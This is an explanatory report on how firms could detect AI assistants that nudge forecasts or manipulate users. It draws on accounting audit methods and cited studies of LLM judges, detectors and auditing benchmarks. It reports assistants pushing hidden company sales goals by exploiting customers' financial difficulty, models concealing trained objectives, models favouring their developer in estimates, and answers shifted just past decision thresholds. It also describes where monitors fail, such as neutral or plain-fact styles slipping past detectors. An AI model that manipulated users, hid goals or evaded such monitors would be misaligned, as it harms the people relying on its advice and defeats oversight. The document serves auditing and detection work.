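| Claude Opus 4 | No | 66% | 2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 11% | 18% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 10% | 27% | 7% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the manipulation, while Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of it but also flagged two-thirds of the clean replies. The newer GPT-5.4 improved little on GPT-4.1, because it raised fewer false alarms but missed more manipulation. Giving GPT-5.4 all ten descriptions at once did not help much either, since its miss rate fell to 18% but its false-alarm rate rose to 21%. Srivastav and his co-authors read the written reasoning of another judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often led the model to treat a manipulative reply as harmless.

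### How many of the flags are right

If 100 of 10,000 replies were manipulative, GPT-4.1 with a description would flag 88 of them, along with 990 clean replies. About one in 12 flagged replies would be manipulative. This precision of about 8% is still better than the accrual models' 2.3% on SEC enforcement cases at the same prevalence. For half of GPT-4.1's flags to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.9%.

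Manipulation may occur in fewer than 1% of everyday conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They rated 0.076% of the conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because the assistant endorsed something the user already believed. If manipulation were that rare, only one in 150 of GPT-4.1's flags would be right.

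However, manipulation is probably concentrated in assistants that have some reason for it. In the running case, a quarter of the forecasts are nudged, so the same error rates would give a precision of 75%. But these error rates come from tests on open manipulation, which is why Srivastav and colleagues call their test a best case.

The judges did poorly even on product promotion, the kind of manipulation most like favouring a vendor. GPT-4.1 missed 32% of the promotion, GPT-5.4 missed 51% and o3 missed 64% when they were given a description of what to look for. Recommending a Mercedes to one person can be sensible advice, and the bias becomes obvious only when an assistant recommends one to everybody who asks about cars.

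A forecast with an 8% contingency allowance doesn't even contain promotional language. If a judge flagged 12% of nudged forecasts and 10% of clean ones, its precision in the running case would be 29%, hardly better than the 25% a firm would get by picking forecasts at random. The 12% and 10% rates are assumptions, since no published study appears to have measured them for a small numerical nudge.

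### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detection on assistants that advise customers on company websites. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to take a $420 refund from an airline or a $150 voucher. They first asked each model 20 times, without a sales goal, which option it would recommend. If it clearly preferred one, they made the other option the company's goal, so a rise in recommendations of that option must have come from the company's instruction.

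The customer also mentioned a personal difficulty, for example that money was extremely tight. In a matched version of the message, the customer said money was not an issue. The experiment collected 619,600 replies from 15 models, 14 of which followed the company's goal. In nine models that anyone can download, the share of replies that pushed the goal rose from 14% without the instruction to 54% with it.

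The researchers then tested whether a detector that could not see the instruction could find replies that used the customer's difficulty to push an option, distinguish them from ordinary sales talk, and tell whether a push came from a company's goal or from the model itself. They compared general-purpose judges with small language models that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples.

Separating exploitation from ordinary sales talk was the hardest task. The best fine-tuned detector was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% with the customer's message as well, compared with 62% for the best general judge and 50% for guessing. The fine-tuned detector did slightly better on GPT and Gemini replies, although it was trained only on replies from other models. It was weakest where customers had a real difficulty, missing 15% to 29% of the exploitative replies from the downloadable models,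 compared with 8% to 16% in the matched versions. This may be because a sympathetic sentence about money worries uses much the same words as an exploitative one.

In a more realistic mix, in which 9.1% of replies were exploitative, one detector found 67% of them, and 65% of its flags were correct, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 3.6%. If that rate held at 1% prevalence, precision would be 16%, twice that of GPT-4.1 in the earlier example.

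These results probably make the judges look somewhat better than they are. Two AI models labelled the replies, and the detection tests included only those on which both agreed, which left out many of the doubtful cases. The researchers also told the labelling models which option the company wanted to sell, which gave them an advantage over an auditor. Newer judges may do better, however, since neither this study nor *Unknown Unknowns* used a GPT-6 model as a judge.

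### When the words look neutral

The detectors could usually tell whether a company's goal lay behind a push, unless the company had told the assistant to hide it. Jiang and his co-authors measured this by the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen push with a goal behind it than to one without. A detector that guesses scores 50%:

| How the assistant presented the goal | Detector's score on the downloadable models |
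|---|---|
| Openly | 95% |
| As a caring friend | 88% |
| As a neutral adviser | 61% |
| As plain facts | 48% |

People also found hidden goals difficult to detect. Two annotators who judged 50 replies in the neutral style were right 56% and 66% of the time. The bottom row matters most for a firm worried about forecasts, because a cost forecast is already written as plain facts.

The detectors improved when their training included examples of hidden goals. Mixed training raised the score for the neutral style from 53% to 84% on GPT and Gemini models. But when the researchers left the plain-facts style out of an otherwise varied training set, the detector scored 80% on that style, compared with almost 100% when it had trained on it. An auditor can't be sure of having examples of the style a particular assistant will use.

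In another test, the researchers swapped the customer's sentence for its opposite and found more than 4,000 cases in which the same reply changed from exploitative to harmless or the reverse. A detector that read only the reply could do no better than guess, while one that also read the customer's sentence was right 96% of the time. Similarly, an 8% contingency allowance may be correct for one project and biased for another, so a judge would need to see the quotes and past overruns as well as the forecast.

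Detectors do better when the manipulation adds something recognisable to the text. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to locate advertisements that a model had blended into its answers. These detectors remained largely reliable when the advertising style changed, but simpler ones did not. This approach helps little with forecasts, because a forecast has to name the vendor whether or not it is biased.

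### Reading the working

A judge may learn more from how the assistant reached its answer than from the answer alone. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents test a hypothesis on each of three datasets. Some agents got neutral instructions, some were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and the rest were told to look for results that supported it. A separate AI auditor then read the full record of each analysis, including the code and intermediate results, and rejected those with invalid methods. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 analyses.

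| Instruction to the agent | Share of analyses rejected |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis is implausible | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Hypothesis is plausible | 22% |
| Look for support | 53% |
| Look hard for support | 57% |

The auditor was checking for bad methods rather than bias, but its rejections can serve as a rough test for slanted instructions. The test catches 57% of analyses by agents told to look hard for support, with a 23% false-alarm rate. If a quarter of all analyses were slanted this way, they would make up 45% of the rejections. The test doesn't detect milder instructions at all, although those also changed the agents' conclusions much less.

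Agents told to look hard for support for a hypothesis found it more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the data. Rejecting analyses whose methods the auditor considered invalid narrowed this gap but did not close it. A firm that accepted only approved analyses could therefore still receive slanted ones.

The auditor also ran on the same model as some of the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rejected only 18% of those agents' analyses, compared with 26% to 48% for agents running on other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been the better analyst, but the auditor may also have missed the kinds of errors that model tends to make.

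### What many conversations add

A judge that is unreliable on single replies can still help to estimate how common manipulation is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that two statisticians published in 1978. They use it to estimate the share of correct answers, but it works in the same way for manipulative ones:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (power − false-alarm rate)

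Suppose a judge with GPT-4.1's 10% false-alarm rate and 88% power flags 17.8% of an assistant's replies. The estimated share of manipulative replies is then (17.8% − 10%) / (88% − 10%), or 10%. Only about half of the flagged replies are manipulative, but the auditor still has a useful estimate of how often the assistant manipulates.

The estimate also depends on the judge's error rates, which an auditor has to measure on replies that people have labelled. If the auditor has 2,000 replies to judge and measures the error rates on 200 labelled clean replies and 200 labelled manipulative ones, the uncertainty formula from Lee and his co-authors gives a 95% range of about 5 percentage points either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to distinguish a share of 10% from zero, but not a share of 1%. To estimate a share of 1% to within one percentage point, the auditor would need about 5,600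 labelled clean replies, even with an unlimited number of replies to judge.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is with a weak judge. Suppose a judge flags 15% of nudged forecasts and 10% of clean ones. If a quarter of the forecasts were nudged, it would flag 11.25% overall. An auditor who wrongly believed the false-alarm rate was 11% would estimate that 6% of forecasts were nudged, instead of 25%. An auditor who believed it was 9% would estimate 38%.

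An auditor can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing conversations in which the assistant had a reason to manipulate with conversations in which it had none. If the judge's false-alarm rate is the same in both groups, it cancels out, as a constant error does in a comparison based on a partitioning variable. With GPT-4.1's error rates, the auditor would need about 240 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting manipulation that occurred in 10% of the first group, and about 19,000 if it occurred in 1%.

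Jiang and colleagues found that when the downloadable models were instructed to hide the goal, detectors and people could rarely tell from one reply whether the model had one. Comparing thousands of replies, however, showed that the hidden goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.2 percentage points more for customers short of money than for customers who said money was not an issue (95% range 8.5 to 11.8). The researchers could run the same model with and without the goal, but an outside auditor would usually have to compare different customers. If the judge tends to flag innocent replies about money worries, that comparison can give a false result, and adding conversations will make it look more certain.

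The firm in the running case has far fewer outputs. Suppose it used a judge that flagged 12% of nudged forecasts and 10% of clean ones, and compared the 100 forecasts for the favoured vendor with the other 300. The firm would detect the difference only about one time in seven.

### Questioning the model

An auditor can also question the model directly instead of waiting for its ordinary replies. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and his co-authors trained a model to seek high scores in ways its developers had not intended, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

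Sheshadri and his co-authors replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtle self-promotion or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which had the model continue a wide variety of texts. The success rate averaged only 22% on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and were then given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, no tool improved on chatting by more than about two percentage points.

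Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, so these figures don't include a false-alarm rate. An investigator that makes ten guesses about a model with no hidden behavior might lead the model's developers to look for ten problems that don't exist.

One of the hidden behaviours resembles a vendor preference. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. It found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs when it used a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. A firm that tried this on its assistant might find one vendor's name appearing unusually often, and would then know to sort its forecasts by whether they involved that vendor.

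This could work for a preference that comes from training, but a company's sales goal is usually in the system prompt, so the auditor would have to test the assistant with that prompt in place. Jiang and his co-authors suggest a simpler solution, in which the platforms that host assistants require companies to register such goals.

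## Applying accrual models to AI forecasts and estimates

A firm that sorts its forecasts by vendor can test the figures instead of having a judge read the text. It can fit an expectation model, as accounting researchers do for accruals, and check whether the residuals are lower for the vendor it thinks the assistant favours. Researchers have tried parts of this test on AI forecasts, but apparently nobody has run all of it on an assistant's ordinary work, so the thresholds below are calculated from assumed error rates.

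### An expectation model for cost forecasts

The firm needs a baseline for each job, meaning an estimate of the cost that does not come from the assistant. It then measures how far the assistant's forecast is from the baseline:

gap = (forecast − baseline) / baseline

A forecast of $980,000 against a baseline of $1,000,000 has a gap of −2%. Some gaps have good explanations. For example, the baseline may be too high for large jobs. The firm can allow for these legitimate drivers in a regression:

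gap = α + β × PART + b × job size + c × difficulty + error

PART is 1 for the favoured vendor's forecasts and 0 for the rest, as in the accrual studies. If the assistant lowers that vendor's forecasts by 2%, β should be about −2%.

The drivers should come from the firm's own records. Suppose the assistant rates each job's difficulty and rates the favoured vendor's jobs as easier than they are. The regression would treat the low forecasts as normal for easy jobs, and β would capture much less of the nudge. The Jones model has a similar weakness when managers inflate revenue.

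It isn't always clear which drivers are legitimate. In the AI bubble question that Betley and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was 6.5 percentage points lower when the user mentioned Anthropic than when they mentioned another company. But some models treated this as a question about the named company's prospects, in which case the name could be a legitimate driver. In another question, the name appeared only as a tag on a social media post about AI research in general, and Opus 4.7 still favoured Anthropic by about 3.2 points.

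Leaving a legitimate driver out of the regression can make it show a nudge that doesn't exist. Suppose the assistant underestimates difficult jobs by 5%, whoever the vendor is. If 60% of the favoured vendor's jobs are difficult and only 20% of the others are, the favoured vendor's forecasts will look 2% too low compared with the others. Struggling companies looked like manipulators for much the same reason. Including difficulty in the regression solves this but reduces the test's power. If the drivers explain half the variation in PART, the standard error of β rises by about 41%.

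### How small a nudge the test can find

Assume that the firm knows the honest figure for every job, and that honest forecasts scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10%. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags an average that is more than 1.645 standard errors too low. For 80% power, the true shift has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that:

detection threshold = 2.49 × standard error

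The standard error for one forecast is 10%, and the detection threshold is 25%. Both shrink by a factor of √n over n forecasts, so detecting a 2% nudge takes about 155 forecasts.

In practice the firm doesn't know how far the assistant's honest forecasts would be from the baseline on average, so it has to compare the 100 suspect forecasts with the other 300:

standard error = 10% × √(1/100 + 1/300) = 1.15%

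This gives a threshold of 2.9%. The nudge in the running case is only 2%, and the test would detect it 53% of the time. A second year of similar forecasts would lower the threshold to 2.0%.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. A rise in steel prices that affects all 400 jobs equally does no harm, because it cancels out of the comparison. But if the favoured vendor has a strike, many of its jobs will cost more than the assistant forecast, and the forecasts will look nudged. The next table shows how the threshold rises if errors within each group have a small correlation and errors in different groups have none:

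| Correlation within each group | Threshold with 100 and 300 forecasts | Threshold with unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.02 | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| 0.05 | 8.3% | 7.9% |

A correlation of only 0.02 would prevent the firm from ever reliably detecting a 2% nudge this way, however many forecasts it collected. If the firm ignored the correlation and used the standard error of 1.15%, its false-alarm rate would be about 20% instead of 5%.

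The same formula shows that some studies of AI forecasting had too little data to reliably detect small effects. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether human forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus moved toward the answers of AI models after the launch of ChatGPT. On his scale, 1 would mean that people moved all the way to the models' answers. He estimated an effect of 0.023 from 179 questions, with a standard error of 0.025, so the study could reliably detect only effects above about 0.06. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect an effect as small as his estimate, but by this formula, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,300.

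### Testing without a suspect

The firm also has to guess which vendor the assistant favours. Suppose it has 20 vendors, with 20 forecasts for each, and no reason to suspect any of them. It could test each vendor against the rest, but at a 5% false-alarm rate per test, an unbiased assistant would trigger at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. To reduce that chance to about 5%, the firm would have to test each vendor at a 0.25% false-alarm rate. The threshold for a vendor would then be 8.4%, compared with 5.7% if the firm had named that vendor in advance.

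Even 20 tests may miss the real preference. An assistant might favour well-known brands, or machines that need a particular company's software, and a list sorted by vendor would split either preference across several vendors.

### Choosing a baseline

The eventual cost of the job is the most obvious baseline, but the firm has to wait for it. A formula based on past jobs is available immediately. *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969) used extrapolations of past figures as a benchmark for business forecasts because they were quick and cheap. The firm could also pay independent analysts to estimate some of the jobs, though this would soon become expensive.

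The next table gives thresholds for each choice, with the same 100 and 300 forecasts. It assumes that the assistant's honest forecasts miss the eventual cost by a standard deviation of 10%:

| Baseline | Baseline's own error | Correlation with the assistant's errors | Spread of the gaps | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual cost | none | none | 10% | 2.9% |
| Formula based on past jobs | 15% | 0 | 18% | 5.2% |
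| Analyst | 10% | 0 | 14% | 4.1% |
| Analyst | 10% | 0.8 | 6% | 1.8% |

The bottom row has the lowest threshold because an analyst who works from the same quotes on the same day as the assistant will make many of the same honest mistakes. For example, neither can foresee next year's steel prices, so the resulting error cancels out when the firm subtracts one forecast from the other.

The firm can also combine baselines, giving more weight to the reliable ones, much as Fiechter and Wallmeier did to estimate true earnings. Combining the formula with the estimates of the analyst whose errors are unrelated to the assistant's would lower the threshold from 4.1% to 3.7%.

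### When the baseline has the same bias

A second AI model is much cheaper than an analyst and can estimate the cost of every job, but its errors will probably resemble the assistant's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings. The residuals of models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. If cost forecasts behaved similarly, the threshold would be about 2.4%, which is apparently better than the threshold when using the eventual cost.

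That threshold assumes the second model is not biased toward the same vendor. If both models understate the vendor's costs by 2%, the gap is zero and no number of forecasts will reveal the bias. If the second model has three-quarters of the assistant's bias, only 0.5% remains visible, and the firm needs 16 times as many forecasts as it would to detect 2%.

Spiro's data show how much bias a tester can miss when the baseline models share it. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their probabilities were too high on average, by 11.8, 7.1 and 14.0 percentage points respectively. A tester who used the average of Claude and Gemini as a baseline for GPT-4o would have measured a bias of about 1.3 points instead of 11.8.

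Spiro also reports that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. He calls the three models a single oracle with noise. But part of this correlation arises because he calculates every model's error by subtracting the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. The résumé residuals have a similar problem, since each is calculated by subtracting the same human rating.

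Multiple-choice questions give cleaner evidence. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so newer assistants may be worse at catching one another's mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different companies sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, although the comparison covered only 46 questions.

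Choosing a checker from a different family of models may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have a correlation of r, then:

chance that both accept = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another way of reading the same activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Lower correlation made little difference because it changes only the second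 term of the formula, while a more accurate checker reduces both terms. A firm should therefore care more about a checker's accuracy than about which company made it.

Models can also have opposite biases. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 tended to answer "yes" when asked whether a scientific advance was feasible, while most other models tended to answer "no". A difference like this does little harm if it affects all vendors equally, because it changes α and not β. A bias toward one vendor is much more harmful if both models share it, because it removes the difference the firm is trying to measure.

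The firm could also fit its expectation model to the assistant's own forecasts. This can still detect manipulation if the assistant nudges only one vendor's forecasts, because the others provide a comparison. But if the assistant lowers every forecast by 2%, perhaps because it leans toward approving projects, the low figures will become the model's baseline and the residuals will average zero.

### Analyses with nothing to check against

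Accounting researchers can start from cash flow, which is easier to verify than earnings. Many analyses have no comparable starting point. In one test by Betley and colleagues, a user choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one asked for research on how much interesting work matters. No later event will show which papers the answer should have included. One well-known paper argues that employees can make their own jobs more meaningful, which favours the duller job. Claude Fable 5 mentioned it in 50% of answers when the duller job was at Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

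When an assistant gives probabilities, a firm can at least check whether they are consistent. Suppose it gives a project a 70% chance of finishing on time and, when asked separately, a 15% chance of finishing late. At those odds, someone could bet on both outcomes for a total of 85 cents and collect $1 either way. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency by this kind of guaranteed profit, which testers can calculate before anyone knows the outcome.

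Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to use such pairs to find the direction of a bias. They gave 16 models 60 scenarios, asked for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure, and calculated:

skew = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

The paper interprets a positive skew as optimism, and 14 of the 16 models had one, between 4.2 and 16.6 points. But the skew equals the estimated chance of success plus the estimated chance of failure, minus 100, so swapping the two estimates doesn't change it. A model that answers 70% for success and 15% for failure has a skew of −15, and so does a model that answers 15% for success and 70% for failure. The results show that most of the models overestimated whichever outcome the question mentioned, which is a fault but not optimism.

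This kind of check cannot detect a consistent nudge. If the evidence supports a 70% chance of success and the assistant answers 80% for success and 20% for failure, the two answers still add up to 100%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same limit with pairs of opposite claims. Contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, and in the remaining cases both models were consistently wrong.

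In Cho and Koshiyama's study, the skew varied between scenarios by a standard deviation of 6 to 12 points, depending on the model. This is similar to the 10% spread assumed for cost forecasts. They also found that when a scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and the average skew was zero. A firm should therefore look for nudges mainly in the parts of a forecast that depend on judgement.

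### What finished jobs add

Once a job is finished, the firm can compare the forecast with the actual cost. The simplest test is whether the average error, counting overestimates and underestimates with opposite signs, differs from zero. Mincer and Zarnowitz also fitted a line through past results:

actual = a + b × forecast

If the forecasts are right on average at every level, a is 0 and b is 1. This test can detect biases that cancel out in the average. For example, an assistant that pulls every forecast toward a standard budget will underestimate expensive jobs and overestimate cheap ones. Its average error could be zero, but b would tend to be above 1.

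These tests can detect bias from only a few forecasts when the forecast errors vary little. In one set that Mincer and Zarnowitz studied, forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963 were 2.4% too low on average. This bias was statistically significant with only eleven forecasts because the errors varied by less than 3% around their average. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) applied the average-error test to individual AI agents in a simulated market and found that GPT-3.5's forecasts were biased at all four time horizons.

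Sorting forecasts by the direction in which a suspected preference would push them can reveal bias that the average error hides. The Bank of Korea forecasts inflation and also tries to keep it at an official target, so it may prefer forecasts close to that target. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, tested forecasts going back to 1999 and found no significant average error at any horizon. They then separated periods when inflation was below the target from periods when it was above. For forecasts one and three quarters ahead, the bank had predicted too much inflation in the low periods and too little in the high ones, and these errors had cancelled out in the full sample.

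The way Seong and Lee sorted the periods may account for some of this result. For one-quarter-ahead forecasts, they used inflation in the quarter when the bank published the forecast, and that quarter was not yet over. If inflation then turned out lower than anyone expected, the period was more likely to count as a low-inflation period, and even an honest forecast would look too high. A partitioning variable should already be known when the forecaster makes the forecast.

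The firm has a harder selection problem, because it learns the eventual cost only for the vendor it chooses. Suppose two vendors would cost the same and the firm always buys from the one with the lower forecast. It will tend to choose forecasts that happen to be too low, so even without a nudge, the winning forecasts will be about 5.6% below the actual cost. If the assistant lowers the favoured vendor's forecasts by 2%, that vendor's winning forecasts will be 7.0% too low and its rival's will be 6.3% too low. The difference is only 0.7 percentage points, because the rival now needs an unusually low forecast to win. To detect the nudge, the firm would need several times as many finished jobs as it would if it knew both vendors' true costs.

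Finished jobs are the nearest equivalent to an accrual's reversal, but they provide less information. A reversal gives researchers two opposite shifts to look for, while a cost forecast that was nudged down leads to one overrun and doesn't make the next forecast too high. The overrun may also be smaller than the nudge if managers cut features to stay within budget.

Detection is also slow. Even without the selection problem, the firm in the running case would need about two years of forecasts to detect a 2% nudge with 80% power. If each job takes a year, the firm would have its answer after about three years, and by then it would probably be using a different AI model.

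### Forecasts just past a cut-off

An assistant could nudge only the forecasts where a small change would reverse the decision. To test for this, the firm could adapt Burgstahler and Dichev's method of looking for a gap in reported earnings just below zero, and compare how often the favoured vendor narrowly wins with how often it narrowly loses.

Suppose that the favoured vendor and its rival are equally expensive on average, and that the difference between their forecasts has a standard deviation of 14%. In about 6 of 100 comparisons, the favoured vendor will lose by less than 2%. An assistant can reverse those decisions by lowering all 100 forecasts by 2%, or by lowering only the six that need it by just enough to win:

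| | All 100 forecasts lowered | Only the six lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reversed | about 6 | about 6 |
| Average shift across the 100 forecasts | 2% | 0.06% |
| Chance that the comparison of averages detects it | 53% | 5.5% |
| Chance that the count of narrow wins and losses detects it | 5% | about 95% |

With the selective nudge, the favoured vendor would have about 11 wins and no losses by margins under 2%, when the firm would expect about 6 of each. The 95% is rough because the counts are so small, and it assumes the assistant takes every opportunity. Still, each test can detect manipulation that the other misses, so a firm should run both.

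An assistant can nudge selectively only if it knows the threshold its answer has to beat. In the giraffe question and others like it, Betley and colleagues supplied the threshold that decided whether the good cause received the money. They set it at the median of each model's ordinary answers, so about half should have fallen on each side. Answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the favoured side about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. A tester could detect the larger bias with 80% power from eight answers, but would need about 240 to detect the smaller one.

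Records of the models' reasoning showed that Claude Opus 4.8's final answer landed on the favoured side of the threshold in 48% of cases where its first estimate was on the other side, but moved away in only 8% of cases where its first estimate was already on the favoured side. Honest revisions should not be so lopsided, so a firm that keeps an assistant's successive drafts could look for the same pattern near its own cut-offs.

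A cluster of forecasts just below a limit can also have an innocent cause. If a firm's managers can approve purchases of up to $1 million without asking the board, vendors who know this will often quote $990,000. The assistant's forecasts would then cluster there because they reflect the quotes. The firm should check whether the quotes show the same cluster before it blames the assistant.

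## Sampling and re-running AI analyses

An auditor can check a bad-debt allowance by recalculating it from the customers' accounts. A firm can likewise check an assistant's forecasts by redoing a sample of them. It can also have the assistant repeat an analysis with one irrelevant detail changed.

### A few badly wrong forecasts

Some distortions, such as a quote the vendor never gave, are clear errors once a reviewer checks them. Auditors can count these in a random sample, just as they count errors in invoices. By the earlier arithmetic, if 4 of the firm's 400 forecasts contain an invented quote, the firm must check 211 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a very large set with the same 1% rate, it must check 299.

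If reviewers recognise only half of the false forecasts they check, the required sample rises from 299 to 598. No sample of the 400 forecasts is large enough, because reviewers who checked all 400 would still have a 6% chance of passing all four false ones. The firm would do better to improve the check, for example by phoning vendors to confirm their quotes.

### Many slightly shifted forecasts

A random sample will easily include some of the nudged forecasts in the running case, but none of them contains anything that a reviewer could count as an error. The firm has to re-perform the work instead. An analyst who has not seen the assistant's forecast prepares another from the same documents, and the firm averages the differences. Here are three invented jobs:

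| Job | Assistant's forecast | Analyst's forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $980,000 | $1,030,000 | −4.9% |
| 2 | $1,210,000 | $1,150,000 | +5.2% |
| 3 | $760,000 | $810,000 | −6.2% |

Each gap looks like an ordinary disagreement. The average gap is −1.9%. Three jobs are too few to tell whether that reflects a bias, but the same average over several hundred would be good evidence of one.

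Auditors call this difference estimation, the survey method that performed badly on customers' accounts, where most records were correct. Forecasts don't have that problem because two estimators hardly ever agree to the dollar, so almost every job yields a difference.

If the analyst makes most of the same honest mistakes as the assistant, we assumed earlier a spread of 6%, and the firm needs about 60 of the favoured vendor's forecasts to detect a 2% nudge with 80% power. If their mistakes are unrelated, we assumed a spread of 14%, and the firm needs about 300 forecasts, three times as many as that vendor has in a year.

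Even 60 re-performed forecasts are enough only if the analyst and the assistant would agree on average without a nudge. Otherwise the firm again has to compare them with other vendors' forecasts. With the smaller spread, it would have to re-perform all 100 of the favoured vendor's forecasts and about 160 of the other vendors'.

### How far honest analysts disagree

The assumed spreads of 6% and 14% may be too low. Researchers have measured how much competent analysts differ by giving many teams the same data. In a 2018 study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Bertran and colleagues recount that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card to almost triple the odds, according to *Intelligence Without Integrity*, and neither the teams' expertise nor their prior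 beliefs explained the variation.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes two larger studies. In one, 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even on the direction of the effect. In the other, results from 164 finance teams varied by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within any one team's analysis.

Some of this human variation may reflect bias. The 73 teams were testing whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and a later reanalysis linked their results to their own views on immigration. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) compared the teams most opposed to immigration with neutral ones. The opponents' average estimate was more negative by about 0.01 standard deviations, much less than the disagreement between individual teams. A firm that re-runs one forecast and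 gets a figure 5% higher therefore learns very little about whether the assistant is biased.

AI agents make such studies much cheaper. Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund. When testing whether trading volume had grown, agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both measures are legitimate, but the choice between them accounted for 95% of the variation between agents. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that had made the same choice it spanned no more than 0.25 points.

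The firm could use this to make re-performance far more precise. If it decides in advance, for every vendor, which past jobs count as comparable and how to set the contingency allowance, the analyst's forecasts should fall much closer to the assistant's. Similarly, when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 football teams, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. But re-performance no longer tests the choices that are fixed. If the analyst adopts the 8% contingency allowance the assistant chose, the re-performed forecast will contain the same nudge, so the firm has to set the allowance itself.

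Agents also agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted the same basic kind of trend line. None used the approach that 58% of the human finance teams preferred, although the wording of the instructions may partly explain this. The agents' choices also differed by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents on Claude Sonnet chose one statistic and every agent on Claude Opus chose another.

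*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) provides more evidence of such habits. Seven models scored the same earnings calls on thirteen measures. If they had disagreed because a call was ambiguous, stock analysts and investors should have disagreed about it too, but the study found no sign that they did. A firm that uses an AI model for re-performance should therefore use the same one for all vendors, so that its habits affect every vendor's forecasts and largely cancel out in the comparison.

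### Running the same analysis twice

The firm can avoid most of this variation by having the assistant repeat its work. The firm copies the file for a job, swaps the two vendors' names wherever they appear, and gives each version to the assistant in a new session. It then compares the two forecasts for the same quote. If the forecast is $980,000 under the favoured vendor's name and $1,000,000 under the rival's, the difference is 2%.

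Steel prices, gaps in the paperwork and the assistant's usual methods are the same in both versions, so errors from these sources tend to cancel out. Random variation between runs remains. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 3%, which is an assumption, the number of pairs needed to detect a 2% shift with 80% power is:

pairs = (2.49 × 3% / 2%)² = about 14

The firm would need about 16 pairs if it also had to estimate the 3% from them. Even in the best case, detecting the same nudge from eventual costs would take about 155 finished jobs.

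The same design can measure the effect of a user's stated wishes. The firm removes "we are hoping to go with Vendor A" from the request and changes nothing else, as in the hospital-merger experiment.

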